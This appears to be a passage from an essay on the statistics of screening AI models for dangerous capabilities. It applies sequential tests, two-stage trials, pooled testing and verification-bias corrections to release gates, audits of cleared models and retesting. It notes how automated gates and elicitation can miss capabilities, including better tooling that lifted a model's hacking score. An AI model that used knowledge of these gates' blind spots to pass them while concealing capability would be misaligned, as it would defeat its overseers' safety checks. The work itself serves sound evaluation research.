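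The method assumes that samples are random and that inspectors never overlook a defect. To find the plan with the least inspection, Dodge and Romig also assumed "uniform product", meaning that the factory's defect rate stays constant. If the rate varies, the plan may require more inspection than necessary, but the buyer's protection still holds for each lot.

When a model scores close to the cutoff, an AI developer could use double sampling and give it a second set of questions before deciding whether to call in experts. This reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it doesn't help if the questions measure the wrong skill, just as repeating the stool test did not find the tumour that wasn't bleeding. A 10% consumer's risk would also be far too high for a flagship model.

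### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, devised the sequential probability ratio test, which can stop after any observation. Wald (1945) described it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

The tester chooses two success rates to tell apart, such as a safe one and a concerning one, and keeps a running likelihood ratio that starts at 1. After each attempt, the tester multiplies it by the probability of that result at the concerning rate, divided by its probability at the safe rate. Let α be the acceptable chance of flagging a safe model and β the acceptable chance of clearing a concerning one. The tester flags the model when the ratio reaches A, clears it when the ratio falls to B, and otherwise continues:

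A = (1 − β) ÷ α

B = β ÷ (1 − α)

The limits follow from what the ratio means. A concerning model is at least A times as likely as a safe one to produce any given series of results that ends in a flag, so the chance of flagging a concerning model (1 − β) must be at least A times the chance of flagging a safe one (α). The same reasoning gives B.

Suppose a developer has a large set of hacking tasks and regards a model that solves 5% of them as safe and one that solves 20% as concerning. The developer accepts a 10% chance of flagging a safe model but only a 1% chance of clearing a concerning one, so A is 9.9 and B is 0.011. Each success multiplies the ratio by 4 (0.20 ÷ 0.05) and each failure by 0.84 (0.80 ÷ 0.95).

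A model that fails every time is cleared after 27 attempts, when the ratio falls to 0.0097. After 26 attempts the ratio is 0.0115, still just above B. A model that succeeds twice in the first four attempts is flagged, because its ratio reaches at least 11.3. One success offsets about eight failures, so two successes spread over 20 attempts would neither clear nor flag the model.

| Successes so far | Flag if they come within the first | Clear after |
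|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 27 attempts |
| 1 | – | 36 attempts |
| 2 | 4 attempts | 45 attempts |
| 3 | 13 attempts | 54 attempts |
| 4 | 22 attempts | 63 attempts |

A fixed-length test with the same error limits would need 62 attempts. Wald's test needs about 44 on average for a model at the safe rate and about 20 for one at the concerning rate. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer attempts on average at either the safe or the concerning rate.

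The test has no maximum length, and it takes longest for models whose success rate falls between the two rates. A model that solves 11% of the tasks would need about 55 attempts on average, and the test would clear it roughly four times in ten. The 1% limit on misses applies only to models that solve at least 20% of the tasks, so the developer should set the concerning rate at the lowest level that would worry it. The developer can also cap the number of attempts and flag any model whose test is unfinished at that point.

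The developer must fix the stopping rule in advance, because a tester who runs an ordinary significance test after every attempt and stops at the first significant result will err much more often than the test's stated error rate.

Wald's calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose a model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others. If the tester picks one task at random and gives it to the model 27 times, the model has an 80% chance of failing every time and being cleared. If the tester draws a new task at random for each attempt, that chance is 0.2%. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) has a similar problem when it uses Wald's test to estimate how much text is needed to show that one language model predicts text better than another. The basic calculation treats samples of text as independent, but a word can depend on others much earlier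 in the text.

### Early drug trials

A phase II cancer trial is an early study of whether a drug shrinks tumours in enough patients to justify a larger trial. Doctors can't easily use Wald's test in these trials, because a patient's response may take weeks or months to appear, so hospitals would have to keep pausing recruitment. In *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials*, Simon (1989) therefore allowed a single pause, at which the trial ends if too few of the first patients have responded. Simon chose the group sizes to minimise the average number of patients who receive a drug that doesn't work.

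Simon's tables include the same pair of rates, 5% and 20%. With a 10% limit on each kind of error, doctors treat 12 patients and stop if none responds. Otherwise they continue to a total of 37, and the drug goes on to further study if at least four respond. A drug with a 5% response rate has a 54% chance of failing at the first stage, and its trial takes 23.5 patients on average. Simon also gives a version with 18 patients in the first stage and 32 in total. It takes slightly more patients on average (26.4), but its smaller maximum suits a hospital that recruits slowly.

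The design is still in use. *A phase 2 study of stereotactic body radiation therapy* describes a trial for head and neck cancer that will stop if six or fewer of the first 11 patients respond, and otherwise continue to 38 patients.

Human uplift trials are slow in the same way, so a developer might test a first group and stop if the model helps none of them. But the developer shouldn't copy Simon's numbers. A model with a 20% success rate has a 7% chance of failing 12 times in a row. Drug researchers can accept that risk because stopping early spares patients a treatment that probably doesn't work. A developer that wanted to miss no more than 1% of such models would need at least 21 failures in a row before stopping.

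The developer also has more reason than doctors testing a drug to stop early after successes, which Simon's design doesn't allow. When a drug looks effective, doctors want to treat more patients to learn how well it works and for how long. If a model has clearly helped several novices in the first group, the developer already knows enough to add safeguards and can measure the size of the effect later.

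Simon warns that a very small first stage may mislead if patients vary a lot, because the first to enrol may not be typical. Volunteers in a capability test vary too, and if the first few have little patience for laboratory work, the model may look less helpful than it is.

### Adaptive benchmarks

Automated tests give results quickly, so they suit sequential methods better than human trials do. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a benchmark once the score is precise enough. By default, the program calculates a range that should contain the true score with 97% probability. In the experiments, it stopped when that range was narrower than five percentage points.

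Pilditch tested the program in nine settings that covered low, middling and high scores and three ways of marking answers. A full run consisted of about 200 questions, each asked ten times. The program would have cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97%, with an average of 81%. Its scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most. The reduction was smallest where scores were middling, because results vary most there. It was also smaller with right-or-wrong marking than with continuous scores.

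Those errors are differences from the full benchmark, so they don't show whether the benchmark itself detects danger. The stated precision may also be overstated. In a simulation with right-or-wrong questions, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

Rare successes are the main risk for safety testing. In another simulation, a model succeeded in 0.65% of attempts, but the program stopped after 120 attempts and estimated the rate at 2.7%. That error overstated the model's capability, but stopping early can also miss a capability entirely. A model with a 1% success rate has a 30% chance of failing 120 independent attempts in a row. Pilditch added a safeguard that requires more evidence when the estimated score is very low. With it, the program stopped after 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%.

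Other methods save effort by choosing which questions to ask. They usually rely on item response theory, which education researchers developed for exams. In a common version, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A question that is far too easy or too hard reveals little, so the program picks one close to the model's estimated ability, updates the estimate and repeats. According to Pilditch, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) cut the number of questions by up to 90% in this way. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the approach also works on safety benchmarks that mix very different kinds of question.

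To estimate a and b, researchers need the answers of many earlier models. This is a weakness when a new model is much better than the old ones, which is when a developer most needs a reliable test. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that after a large improvement, methods based on past results may do little better than picking questions at random. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) avoids the problem by building on Wald's test and related methods, which need no past results.

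Ling and colleagues also point out that telling apart two models of similar ability may take almost the full benchmark. Running questions in sequence can take longer than running them all at once, even if it uses less computing power. Scores are also harder to compare when each model answers different questions, which matters for the Frontier Model Forum's relative assessments.

Wald's kind of rule suits a first-stage test better than Pilditch's because the developer only has to decide whether a model is above the cutoff, not measure its score precisely. If the cutoff is 20% and the model is solving most of the tasks, the developer can stop after a few attempts. A rule based on precision would require more attempts to determine whether the score is 68% or 72%.

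### Pooled blood tests

In 1943, Robert Dorfman proposed a way to test US army recruits for syphilis with fewer laboratory tests. The laboratory mixes blood from k people and tests the mixture. If the result is negative, the laboratory clears all k people. If the result is positive, the laboratory tests each person separately.

Each person's share of the pooled test is 1/k. If p is the prevalence, the chance that a pool contains at least one infected person is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and everyone in such a pool needs a test of their own. The expected number of tests per person is therefore

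1/k + 1 − (1 − p)^k

At 1% prevalence, the best pool size is 11, and the formula gives 0.20 tests per person. Testing 10,000 people would take about 1,960 tests. About 909 of these are for the pools, and the rest are for the people in the roughly 95 pools that test positive.

| Prevalence | Best pool size | Tests per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.43 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.82 |
| 50% | No pooling | 1 |

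Above about 31% prevalence, pooling requires more tests than testing everyone separately, because too many pools are positive. Health services used pooling widely during the COVID-19 pandemic. For example, the Chinese city of Qingdao tested about 11 million people in pools of ten.

The formula assumes that the test can still detect one infected sample diluted by the others. It also assumes that infections are independent. If they run in families, pooling relatives together saves even more tests, because the infected people fall into fewer pools.

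### Clearing a model by its family

Developers can't mix models together as a laboratory mixes blood, but they can test the strongest member of a family and, if it is safe, clear the rest. In a family of k models where the strongest has a probability q of being flagged, the expected number of assessments per model is

[1 + q × (k − 1)] ÷ k

assuming that a flag means testing all the others. For a family of ten, this is 0.19 if q is 10% and 0.55 if q is 50%.

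The developer may not need to test all the others, because models, unlike blood samples, have a rough order of strength. If the strongest of the ten is flagged, the developer can test the middle one of the remaining nine, then repeat this with only the stronger or weaker half, depending on the result. If the order is right, the developer will find the line between flagged and unflagged models in at most four assessments after the first.

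OpenAI applies similar reasoning to models made by distilling, fine-tuning or quantizing a model that it has already judged to be below its High threshold. These derived models ordinarily need no additional safety measures, "barring reason to believe a significant increase in capability has occurred". Distillation trains a new, usually smaller model on an existing model's outputs. Fine-tuning trains a model further, often for a particular task. Quantizing stores a model's weights with less numerical precision so that the model costs less to run.

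A negative pooled test is direct evidence about everyone whose blood is in the pool, whereas a test on a parent model is direct evidence only about the parent. Clearing the parent's descendants as well assumes that none of them is more dangerous. That assumption is safest for quantized models, because lower precision adds no new knowledge. It is also reasonable for a small model distilled from the parent alone, but less so if the developer adds other training data or a second teacher.

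Fine-tuning is the most likely to invalidate the inference, because its purpose is often to make a model better at something. A model that was weak at biology may become dangerous after specialised training on laboratory protocols, even if its general ability stays the same or falls. The family member that is strongest on average may then no longer be the strongest in the area that matters. METR's rule guards against this by triggering fuller evaluation when a model has had special training on chemical or biological data.

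A model can also become more dangerous without further training if the developer connects it to new tools. OpenAI's policy requires a new assessment when a significant change means the old one no longer applies. Significant changes include adding major features, letting customers fine-tune the model and publishing its weights. The policy also covers distilled models and minor updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

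But somebody has to notice an unexpected increase, and the developer may have no reason to suspect one if a derived model skips the automated tests because of its parent's result. As a precaution, the developer could run these tests on every derived model, which would take little effort. Clearing by family would then save only the experts' time. The developer could also audit a few of the models it had cleared.

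As in the Forum's relative assessments, one wrong clearance carries over to every later model that relies on it. A parent model just below the threshold is also a poor basis for clearing its family, since a small improvement could put a descendant above the threshold.

The rule does not exempt models derived from a parent at or above High, so it is of little use for descendants of OpenAI's November flagships, which the company rated High or above in both biology and cybersecurity. The developer has to test these descendants individually, like samples from a pool that has tested positive, even though a heavily reduced version may well be harmless.

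### When the success rate changes during the test

All these designs assume that the quantity they measure stays fixed during testing. Dodge and Romig minimised inspection for a factory with a constant defect rate, and Dorfman's formula assumes that each person's infection status is settled before the laboratory draws blood. Wald and Simon assume the same chance of success for every attempt or patient. Pilditch warns that changes in a model's behaviour during testing could make the decision to stop unreliable.

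In AI testing, the success rate can also change because testers find better prompts or tools, so it depends partly on their effort. Suppose the model in the hacking example fails 20 times with a poor set-up. The testers then improve its tools, and it succeeds in two of the next four attempts. Counting all 24 attempts gives a likelihood ratio of 0.37, so the test continues, even though 20 of them relied on a set-up that no competent attacker would use. Counting only the last four gives 11.3, which is enough to flag the model.

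The testers should therefore restart the count whenever they improve the set-up, and clear the model only if it fails often enough with the best set-up they have found. This raises the number of false alarms. With the limits in the example, a safe model has about a 6% chance of being flagged with each set-up, and about a 27% chance of being flagged at least once over five set-ups. This increase is usually acceptable, because a false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second look.

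## Finding out what the first test misses

Better set-ups and stricter stopping rules reduce the number of dangerous models that the first-stage test clears, but they don't show the developer how many still get through. If experts examine only the flagged models, they won't find the dangerous ones that the test missed. Sending mainly flagged cases on to the reference standard distorts a test's measured accuracy, a problem called verification bias.

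Suppose a developer has screened 200 models. The automated test flagged 40, and experts found that 20 of those were dangerous. Nobody examined the 160 models that the test cleared.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Not examined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test flagged | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Test cleared | 0 | 0 | 160 | 160 |

The test flagged all 20 models that the developer knows to be dangerous, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. It would appear to be 100% even if half of the cleared models were dangerous. The test also flagged all 20 models known to be harmless, so its specificity appears to be zero, which is an underestimate. Only the positive predictive value of 50% is reliable, because the experts examined every flagged model.

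Now suppose the experts also examine 16 of the 160 cleared models, chosen at random, and find that one is dangerous. They have examined a tenth of the cleared models, so probably about ten of the 160 are dangerous. The test's sensitivity is then 20 out of 30, or 67%, and its specificity is 150 out of 170, or 88%.

That estimate rests on a single model, and its 95% confidence interval runs from one missed model to about 46. The test's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 95%, so the audit shows little more than that the test is imperfect.

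Medical researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had the bias and their authors hadn't recognised it. A later review of 112 studies in major journals found the bias in 54%.

### Biopsies for men with normal results

The usual first-stage test for prostate cancer measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. The reference standard is a biopsy, in which a doctor takes small samples of the prostate with a needle. In the late 1980s, doctors widely adopted a PSA cutoff of 4.0 nanograms per millilitre, and almost nobody below it had a biopsy. For nearly two decades, doctors generally thought prostate cancer was very rare below that level.

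The main purpose of the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial was to test a drug, finasteride, on 18,882 men aged 55 or over. All the men had a PSA test and a physical examination every year. After seven years, the researchers offered a biopsy to everyone who had not already been diagnosed with prostate cancer, including those whose test results had been normal.

In the placebo group, 2,950 men had a biopsy after seven years in which their PSA never exceeded 4.0 and their examinations were always normal. Of these men, 449 (15.2%) had cancer, and 67 of those cancers (14.9%) were high-grade, meaning the cells looked aggressive under a microscope. According to *Getting It Right*, a report on clinical trials, men with normal results throughout accounted for more than half of the cancers in the placebo group.

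No level of PSA was low enough to rule out cancer. Among men with a PSA of 0.5 ng/ml or less, 6.6% had cancer, compared with 26.9% of those between 3.1 and 4.0. High-grade cancer was rarer but rose more steeply with PSA, from about 0.8% of men in the lowest band to 6.7% in the highest.

Biopsies from men on both sides of the cutoff made it possible to estimate the test's sensitivity. In *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, Ankerst, Chi and colleagues analysed 5,587 men from the placebo group who had at least one biopsy, of whom 1,225 had cancer. The last column of the table covers only the 57 most aggressive cancers.

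| PSA cutoff (ng/ml) | Sensitivity, any cancer | Specificity, any cancer | Sensitivity, most aggressive cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 83.4% | 38.9% | 94.7% |
| 2.1 | 52.6% | 72.5% | 86.0% |
| 3.1 | 32.2% | 86.7% | 68.4% |
| 4.1 | 20.5% | 93.8% | 50.9% |

At roughly the cutoff doctors had been using, the test missed four in five cancers. If doctors had biopsied only the men above the cutoff, the test's sensitivity would have appeared to be 100%.

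The true figure for ordinary screening is probably better than 20.5%. The trial admitted only men whose PSA was 3.0 or lower at the start, which excluded many of the cancers the test finds most easily. Also, about a third of the eligible men never had a biopsy, and those who agreed to one may have differed from those who didn't.

Whether all of these misses matter is also disputed. Zepf, in *Tips from Other Journals*, relays a caution that the 15% rate was no surprise, since autopsies often find prostate cancer in men who died of something else. He also relays that cancers in men with low PSA are less likely to cause harm. On that view, many of the missed cancers would have been overdiagnoses if the test had caught them. The last column of the table partly supports this, since the same cutoff catches a fifth of all cancers but half of the most aggressive ones, though half is still a poor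 result.

An AI developer could face the same dispute. If experts look hard enough at a cleared model, they will usually find something worrying it can do. The developer has to decide before the audit what counts as a miss, and the natural choice is the capability threshold.

### Correcting for the cases nobody examined

Researchers can rarely give everyone the reference standard, so they estimate what it would have found. Begg and Greenes devised a widely used correction, which needs only simple arithmetic. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a hypothetical scan for cancer:

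| Scan result | People scanned | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Counting only the people who had a biopsy gives a sensitivity of 50 out of 55, or 91%. The correction assumes that the rest of each row has cancer at the same rate as the people with biopsies. That gives 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among people with normal ones, and the sensitivity falls to 57%. The specificity rises from 58% to 91%. In general,

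corrected sensitivity = (n₁ × d₁) ÷ (n₁ × d₁ + n₀ × d₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people the test flagged and cleared, and d₁ and d₀ are the shares with the condition among those in each group who had the reference standard.

The method assumes that, among people with the same test result, chance alone decides who gets the reference standard, but doctors don't usually choose patients at random. They might order a biopsy after a normal scan because the patient has worrying symptoms, in which case the 40 people with biopsies are more likely to have cancer than the other 360. If the cancer rate among the 360 were half the rate among the 40, the scan would have missed about 28 cancers instead of 50, and its sensitivity would be 71%.

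de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that researchers can't test this assumption with the data they have, because the information that would contradict it is missing. They recommend recording everything that might have influenced the choice and using it to estimate the missing results, a method called multiple imputation. Picking people at random is simpler where it is possible, because it makes the assumption true.

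Random selection doesn't solve the problem of small numbers. Cronin and Vickers recalculated their example with fewer cancers among the 40 people who had a biopsy after a normal scan. The corrected sensitivity is 77% with two cancers instead of five, 87% with one, and 100% with none. They found a published study of a test for human papillomavirus that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had no false negatives. A single false negative would have lowered the figure to 70%.

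They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which a tenth received the reference standard, mostly those with high scores. The corrected estimates were right on average but varied as much as those from a study of only 100 people who all received the reference standard.

Two-phase sampling makes better use of a limited number of examinations. Everyone first takes the cheap test. Researchers then examine a random sample from each band of scores, usually taking a larger share from bands where they expect more cases, and weight each result by the number of people it represents.

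Suppose that 40 of the 160 cleared models scored just below the cutoff and 120 scored far below it. The developer examines ten from the first group and six from the second, so each examined model represents four in the first group and 20 in the second. If the developer finds one dangerous model in the first group and none in the second, the first test caught an estimated 20 of 24 dangerous models, a sensitivity of 83%. If the one dangerous model is in the second group instead, the estimate is 20 of 40, or 50%.

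A developer that examines only the models near the cutoff, where most of the misses should be, has to assume that the lowest band contains no dangerous models. The PSA trial found cancer even in its lowest band, and the lowest band of a first-stage test often contains the most cases.

If the first stage is a panel of tests, the developer can apply the correction separately to each combination of results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* does this for three prostate screening tests. Each extra test splits the same few audits among more combinations.

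### Random audits of cleared models

To audit its automated test, a developer would randomly choose some of the models the test cleared and give them the full second-stage assessment. A developer that follows the cost rule already sends its flagships to experts regardless of score, so it has second-stage results for any flagship that scored low. Those results can't replace a random audit, because a flagship is more likely to be dangerous than a small model with the same score.

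The audit must also be as thorough as the assessment of flagged models. In prostate screening, men with high PSA often have several more biopsies if the first finds nothing, so doctors search harder for cancer in the people the test flagged. If experts spend three weeks on each flagged model and two days on each audited one, they will miss more capabilities in the audited models, and the automated test will look better than it is. The developer can guard against this by mixing the audited models with the flagged ones and not telling the experts the scores.

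Most audits will probably find nothing, and a clean record can establish at most an upper limit on the share of cleared models that are dangerous. If that share is m, the chance that n random audits all come back clean is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3 ÷ n. After n clean audits, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table uses an invented price of $2 million per assessment.

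| Clean audits in a row | Share of cleared models that could still be dangerous | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | $40 million |
| 60 | 5% | $120 million |
| 300 | 1% | $600 million |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | $2.4 billion |

The exact figure for 20 audits is 13.9%, so the rule slightly overestimates for small numbers. The 15% is a share of the cleared models, not of the dangerous ones. In the example with 160 cleared models, 15% would be 24 models. If the test had caught 20 dangerous models and missed 24, its sensitivity would be 45%.

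A single company can't reach numbers like these. The hypothetical developer described earlier releases 40 models a year and clears 30 of them on the automated test alone. Auditing three of the 30 would cost $6 million a year, a tenth of what the gate saves, and the developer would need almost seven years to complete 20 audits. By then it would have replaced both the models and the test several times, so the early audits would provide little evidence about the current test.

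Auditing some of the models that the first test clears helps the developer estimate how likely a cleared model is to be dangerous. That estimate is relevant to every other model the test has cleared or will clear. Under the cost rule, a cleared model isn't worth assessing for its own sake if its chance of being dangerous is below 0.25%, but the developer can't know that the chance is so low without auditing some models.

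A single positive result can therefore be expensive. One dangerous model in 16 audits implies that about 6% of the cleared models are dangerous, far above the formula's 1.5% threshold for calling in experts. The developer should then examine the other 144 cleared models, at a cost of $288 million, or at least those that scored highest and those with the most users. A company that expects this cost has a reason not to audit, which is an argument for having somebody else choose which models to audit.

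Part of the audit can be much cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular reran some of their private hacking tests with far larger limits on how long a model could work. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The average run cost about $10, so a developer could afford to rerun its automated tests this way on every cleared model.

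A longer run can reveal only the misses that came from stopping too soon. Even a run of 50 million tokens can stop too soon, since AISI later found that the newest models scored higher still with more than 100 million.

A developer with few models can avoid verification bias by giving every model the second test, whatever the first one shows. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a family of openly released Swiss models, reports that the developers evaluate every release candidate by hand. For dangers such as weapons and hacking, they also test versions altered to stop refusing requests, and they give early access to outside specialists, including a government laboratory for chemical and biological threats. This policy is sensible because nobody can recall the weights after release. It would also provide unbiased data on any automated test given to the same candidates, though only for a handful of models.

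### Pooling audits across developers

If twelve developers each audited three cleared models in a year, they would have 36 results. If none of those audits found a dangerous model, the share of cleared models that are dangerous would be put below about 8%, a tighter bound than one company could reach in seven years. The calculation treats all 36 as audits of one test, but each developer has its own test and its own cutoff.

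Pooling can hide a bad test among good ones. Suppose eleven of the developers never clear a dangerous model, while 30% of the models that the twelfth clears are dangerous. Its three audits have a 34% chance of finding no dangerous models, and the pooled results would then show none for all twelve developers. The pooled figure is an average, and the public has more reason to care about the developer with the worst test.

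The developers also disagree about what they are testing for. Zhang compared how twelve of them describe possible attackers in their safety policies. One describes an attacker who has the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others write only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and three give no description. The same cleared model could therefore count as a miss under one developer's policy but not under another's.

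Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, found similar differences in how companies measure uplift, the extra ability a model gives someone trying to cause harm. The companies use different tasks, scoring and reporting, so their results can't be compared or combined. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep secure registries of results and pool data from different developers.

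An institute could go further and run the audits itself, using one definition of danger and one method. AISI already tests models from several companies in three tiers. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes automated tests that take a few days, a middle tier that takes one to two weeks and includes some manual work, and a top tier that takes several weeks and includes full red-teaming and sometimes human trials. Worrying or surprising results in one tier trigger the next. The lower tiers therefore act as gates, and AISI lists as an open question whether they produce false negatives. It could find out by sending a random sample of models that pass the first tier straight to the third.

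Even then, 36 models may provide much less evidence than 36 independent ones would, because the test is likely to make the same mistake about related models. In the extreme case, where each family is either all dangerous or all harmless, 20 clean audits spread over five families provide only as much evidence as five independent audits. The dangerous share could then be as high as 45%.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose another way to get more from existing human trials, which is to use them to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Developers would run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift crossed a set level. The spot checks are important because, if developers have run trials mainly on models with high scores, predictions for low scorers are guesswork, and only trials on low scorers can correct them.

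### When the second stage is wrong too

The calculations so far treat the expert assessment as infallible, but AI has no agreed reference standard. Suppose that experts recognise only 80% of dangerous models. The true number among the flagged models would then be about 25 rather than the 20 they confirmed, and the audit's estimate of ten missed models would rise to 12.5. The automated test's estimated sensitivity would stay at 67%, because both numbers grow in the same proportion.

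The estimate of the automated test's sensitivity is too high when the experts tend to miss the same dangerous models as the test, which is an example of conditional dependence. If the test flagged 25 dangerous models and cleared another 25, its true sensitivity is 50%. Experts who recognise 80% of the flagged ones but only 40% of the cleared ones would find 20 and 10, and so estimate the sensitivity at about 67%. The rule of three also becomes less reassuring, because if auditors recognise only 40% of dangerous models, 20 clean audits are compatible with a dangerous share of about 35%.

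False alarms distort an audit in the opposite direction, and the distortion is worse when true cases are rare. If the experts wrongly flag 10% of harmless models, as in the earlier example, 16 audits of harmless models have an 81% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The one model that the audit flagged as dangerous could therefore easily be harmless. The developer should have a different team re-examine it before spending $288 million on the others.

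Many human uplift trials, which might seem a better standard than expert opinion, are very small. Vaccaro and colleagues list published trials with as few as eight people in each group. If a trial of that size scored each person only as a success or a failure, and the model raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, the difference would be statistically significant only about 22% of the time. Real trials usually award partial marks, which makes an effect easier to detect, but a result of "no significant uplift" from 16 people is still weak evidence that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter.

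Statisticians can judge tests without a perfect standard. Latent class analysis treats the true condition as unknown and estimates it from the pattern of agreement between several tests. Three yes-or-no tests produce eight possible patterns of results, whose frequencies provide seven independent figures. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. The equations can be solved, provided the three tests' errors are independent.

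That condition is hard to accept for AI tests. If an automated test, a red team and a human trial all miss the same dangerous models, the analysis will classify those models as harmless and overestimate the accuracy of all three tests. Allowing for shared errors adds more unknowns than the data can determine, so the analyst has to fill in values by judgment. With 20 or 30 models spread over eight patterns, most patterns would also contain at most two models.

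Two tests are enough when they are given to two groups with different prevalence, such as flagship and small models. But this design requires each test to be equally accurate in both groups, and COVID-19 antigen tests were not equally sensitive in people with and without symptoms. Latent class methods can't replace a reference standard for AI, but they are useful for showing how much a conclusion depends on such assumptions.

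### Misses that come to light after release

Developers that don't audit still learn something about cleared models from what happens after release. Medicine uses follow-up in the same way, as in the Dutch estimates of the stool test's sensitivity.

Checking positives by one method and negatives by another can create its own bias, called differential verification bias. De Groot and colleagues give the example of a test for elbow fractures that checks whether the patient can straighten the arm. Patients who couldn't had an X-ray, while those who could were meant to get only a phone call about a week later. But 181 of them were X-rayed by mistake. De Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to correct the results, and found that a normal result was less reliable than the original study had reported. Its negative predictive value was below the 97% that doctors wanted.

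A lack of reported harm after release is weaker evidence than the telephone call, because a patient with a broken elbow will probably mention that it still hurts, whereas someone who has used a model to plan an attack will keep quiet about it. Follow-up also measures only whether anyone has misused the capability, so a harmless first year doesn't show that the capability is absent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some error-prone models had scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, which implies that some harms appear only once people use a model.

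One documented case is close to an example of outsiders finding a missed capability after release. In 2024, Meta published a set of hacking tests called CyberSecEval 2 and concluded that current language models did poorly on them and were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model already on sale, averaged 0.05 out of 1 on the tests of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, raised the same model's score to 1.00 by giving it a debugger and other tools, room to reason, and several attempts.

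Meta's test was a public benchmark, not a release gate, so no developer had cleared GPT-4 Turbo because of it. The tasks were also small artificial programs, and Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work. Meta's low score badly understated what the model could do on those tasks, but Meta's judgment about real attacks may well have been right at the time.

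The same experiment shows why discoveries of this kind can't replace audits. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 after 20 attempts at the original test and only 0.21 after 20 attempts with the tools, so Meta's method had barely underrated it. If Glazunov and Brand had tried only that model, the test would have looked sound. Outside researchers choose the models and tasks that seem most promising, and they have little reason to publish when they find nothing. Their discoveries can therefore prove that a test misses dangerous models, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

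## How often to screen again

An audit estimates how many dangerous models a test misses when it is run, but even a correct result can go out of date. Someone with a healthy bowel today may have a tumour in two years, and a developer can make a harmless model dangerous with a few more weeks of training. A screening programme therefore has to decide how soon to test the same people again.

### The silent phase of a disease

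Many cancers go through a detectable preclinical phase, when a test could find them but the patient has no symptoms. An interval cancer is one diagnosed because of symptoms after a negative test and before the next test is due. Lead time is how much earlier screening finds a cancer than symptoms would have.

Suppose the silent phase lasts exactly three years, each test during that phase has 90% sensitivity, and test errors are independent. The table shows how many cancers would cause symptoms between tests.

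| Time between tests | Tested but missed | Never tested while silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 2 years | 5.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 4 years | 7.5% | 25% | 32.5% |
| 6 years | 5% | 50% | 55% |

With tests every two years, every cancer is present for at least one test before it causes symptoms, and half are present for two. With tests every four years, a quarter of cancers begin and cause symptoms between tests, so a more sensitive test wouldn't find them. Real tumours also grow at different speeds. The fastest-growing ones have the shortest silent phases, so testing at an interval that suits the average tumour will miss many of the most aggressive ones.

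A perfect test every two years would find these cancers an average of two years before symptoms. That lead time helps only if earlier treatment works better. If a patient would die in 2030 either way, diagnosis in 2024 instead of 2026 lengthens survival after diagnosis from four years to six, but the patient lives no longer. Likewise, an early warning about an AI model is useless if the developer doesn't act on it.

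The Dutch bowel cancer programme tests people every two years. At the higher cutoff, its estimated sensitivity was 82.9%, which implies that about 17% of cancers among those tested surfaced before the next round. At the lower cutoff, about 10% did.

### Missed last time or new since

The last test may have missed an interval cancer, or the cancer may have become detectable only afterwards. A more sensitive test or a lower cutoff reduces the number missed, but catching cancers that become detectable between tests requires testing more often.

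In the Dutch figures, the screening interval was two years at both cutoffs, but there were 13.8 interval cancers per 10,000 people cleared at the higher cutoff and 9.5 at the lower one. So the lower cutoff would probably have caught roughly four of every 14 interval cancers that occurred at the higher one. The rest include new cancers and ones that had bled too little to exceed either cutoff, and the rates alone don't show how many were of each kind.

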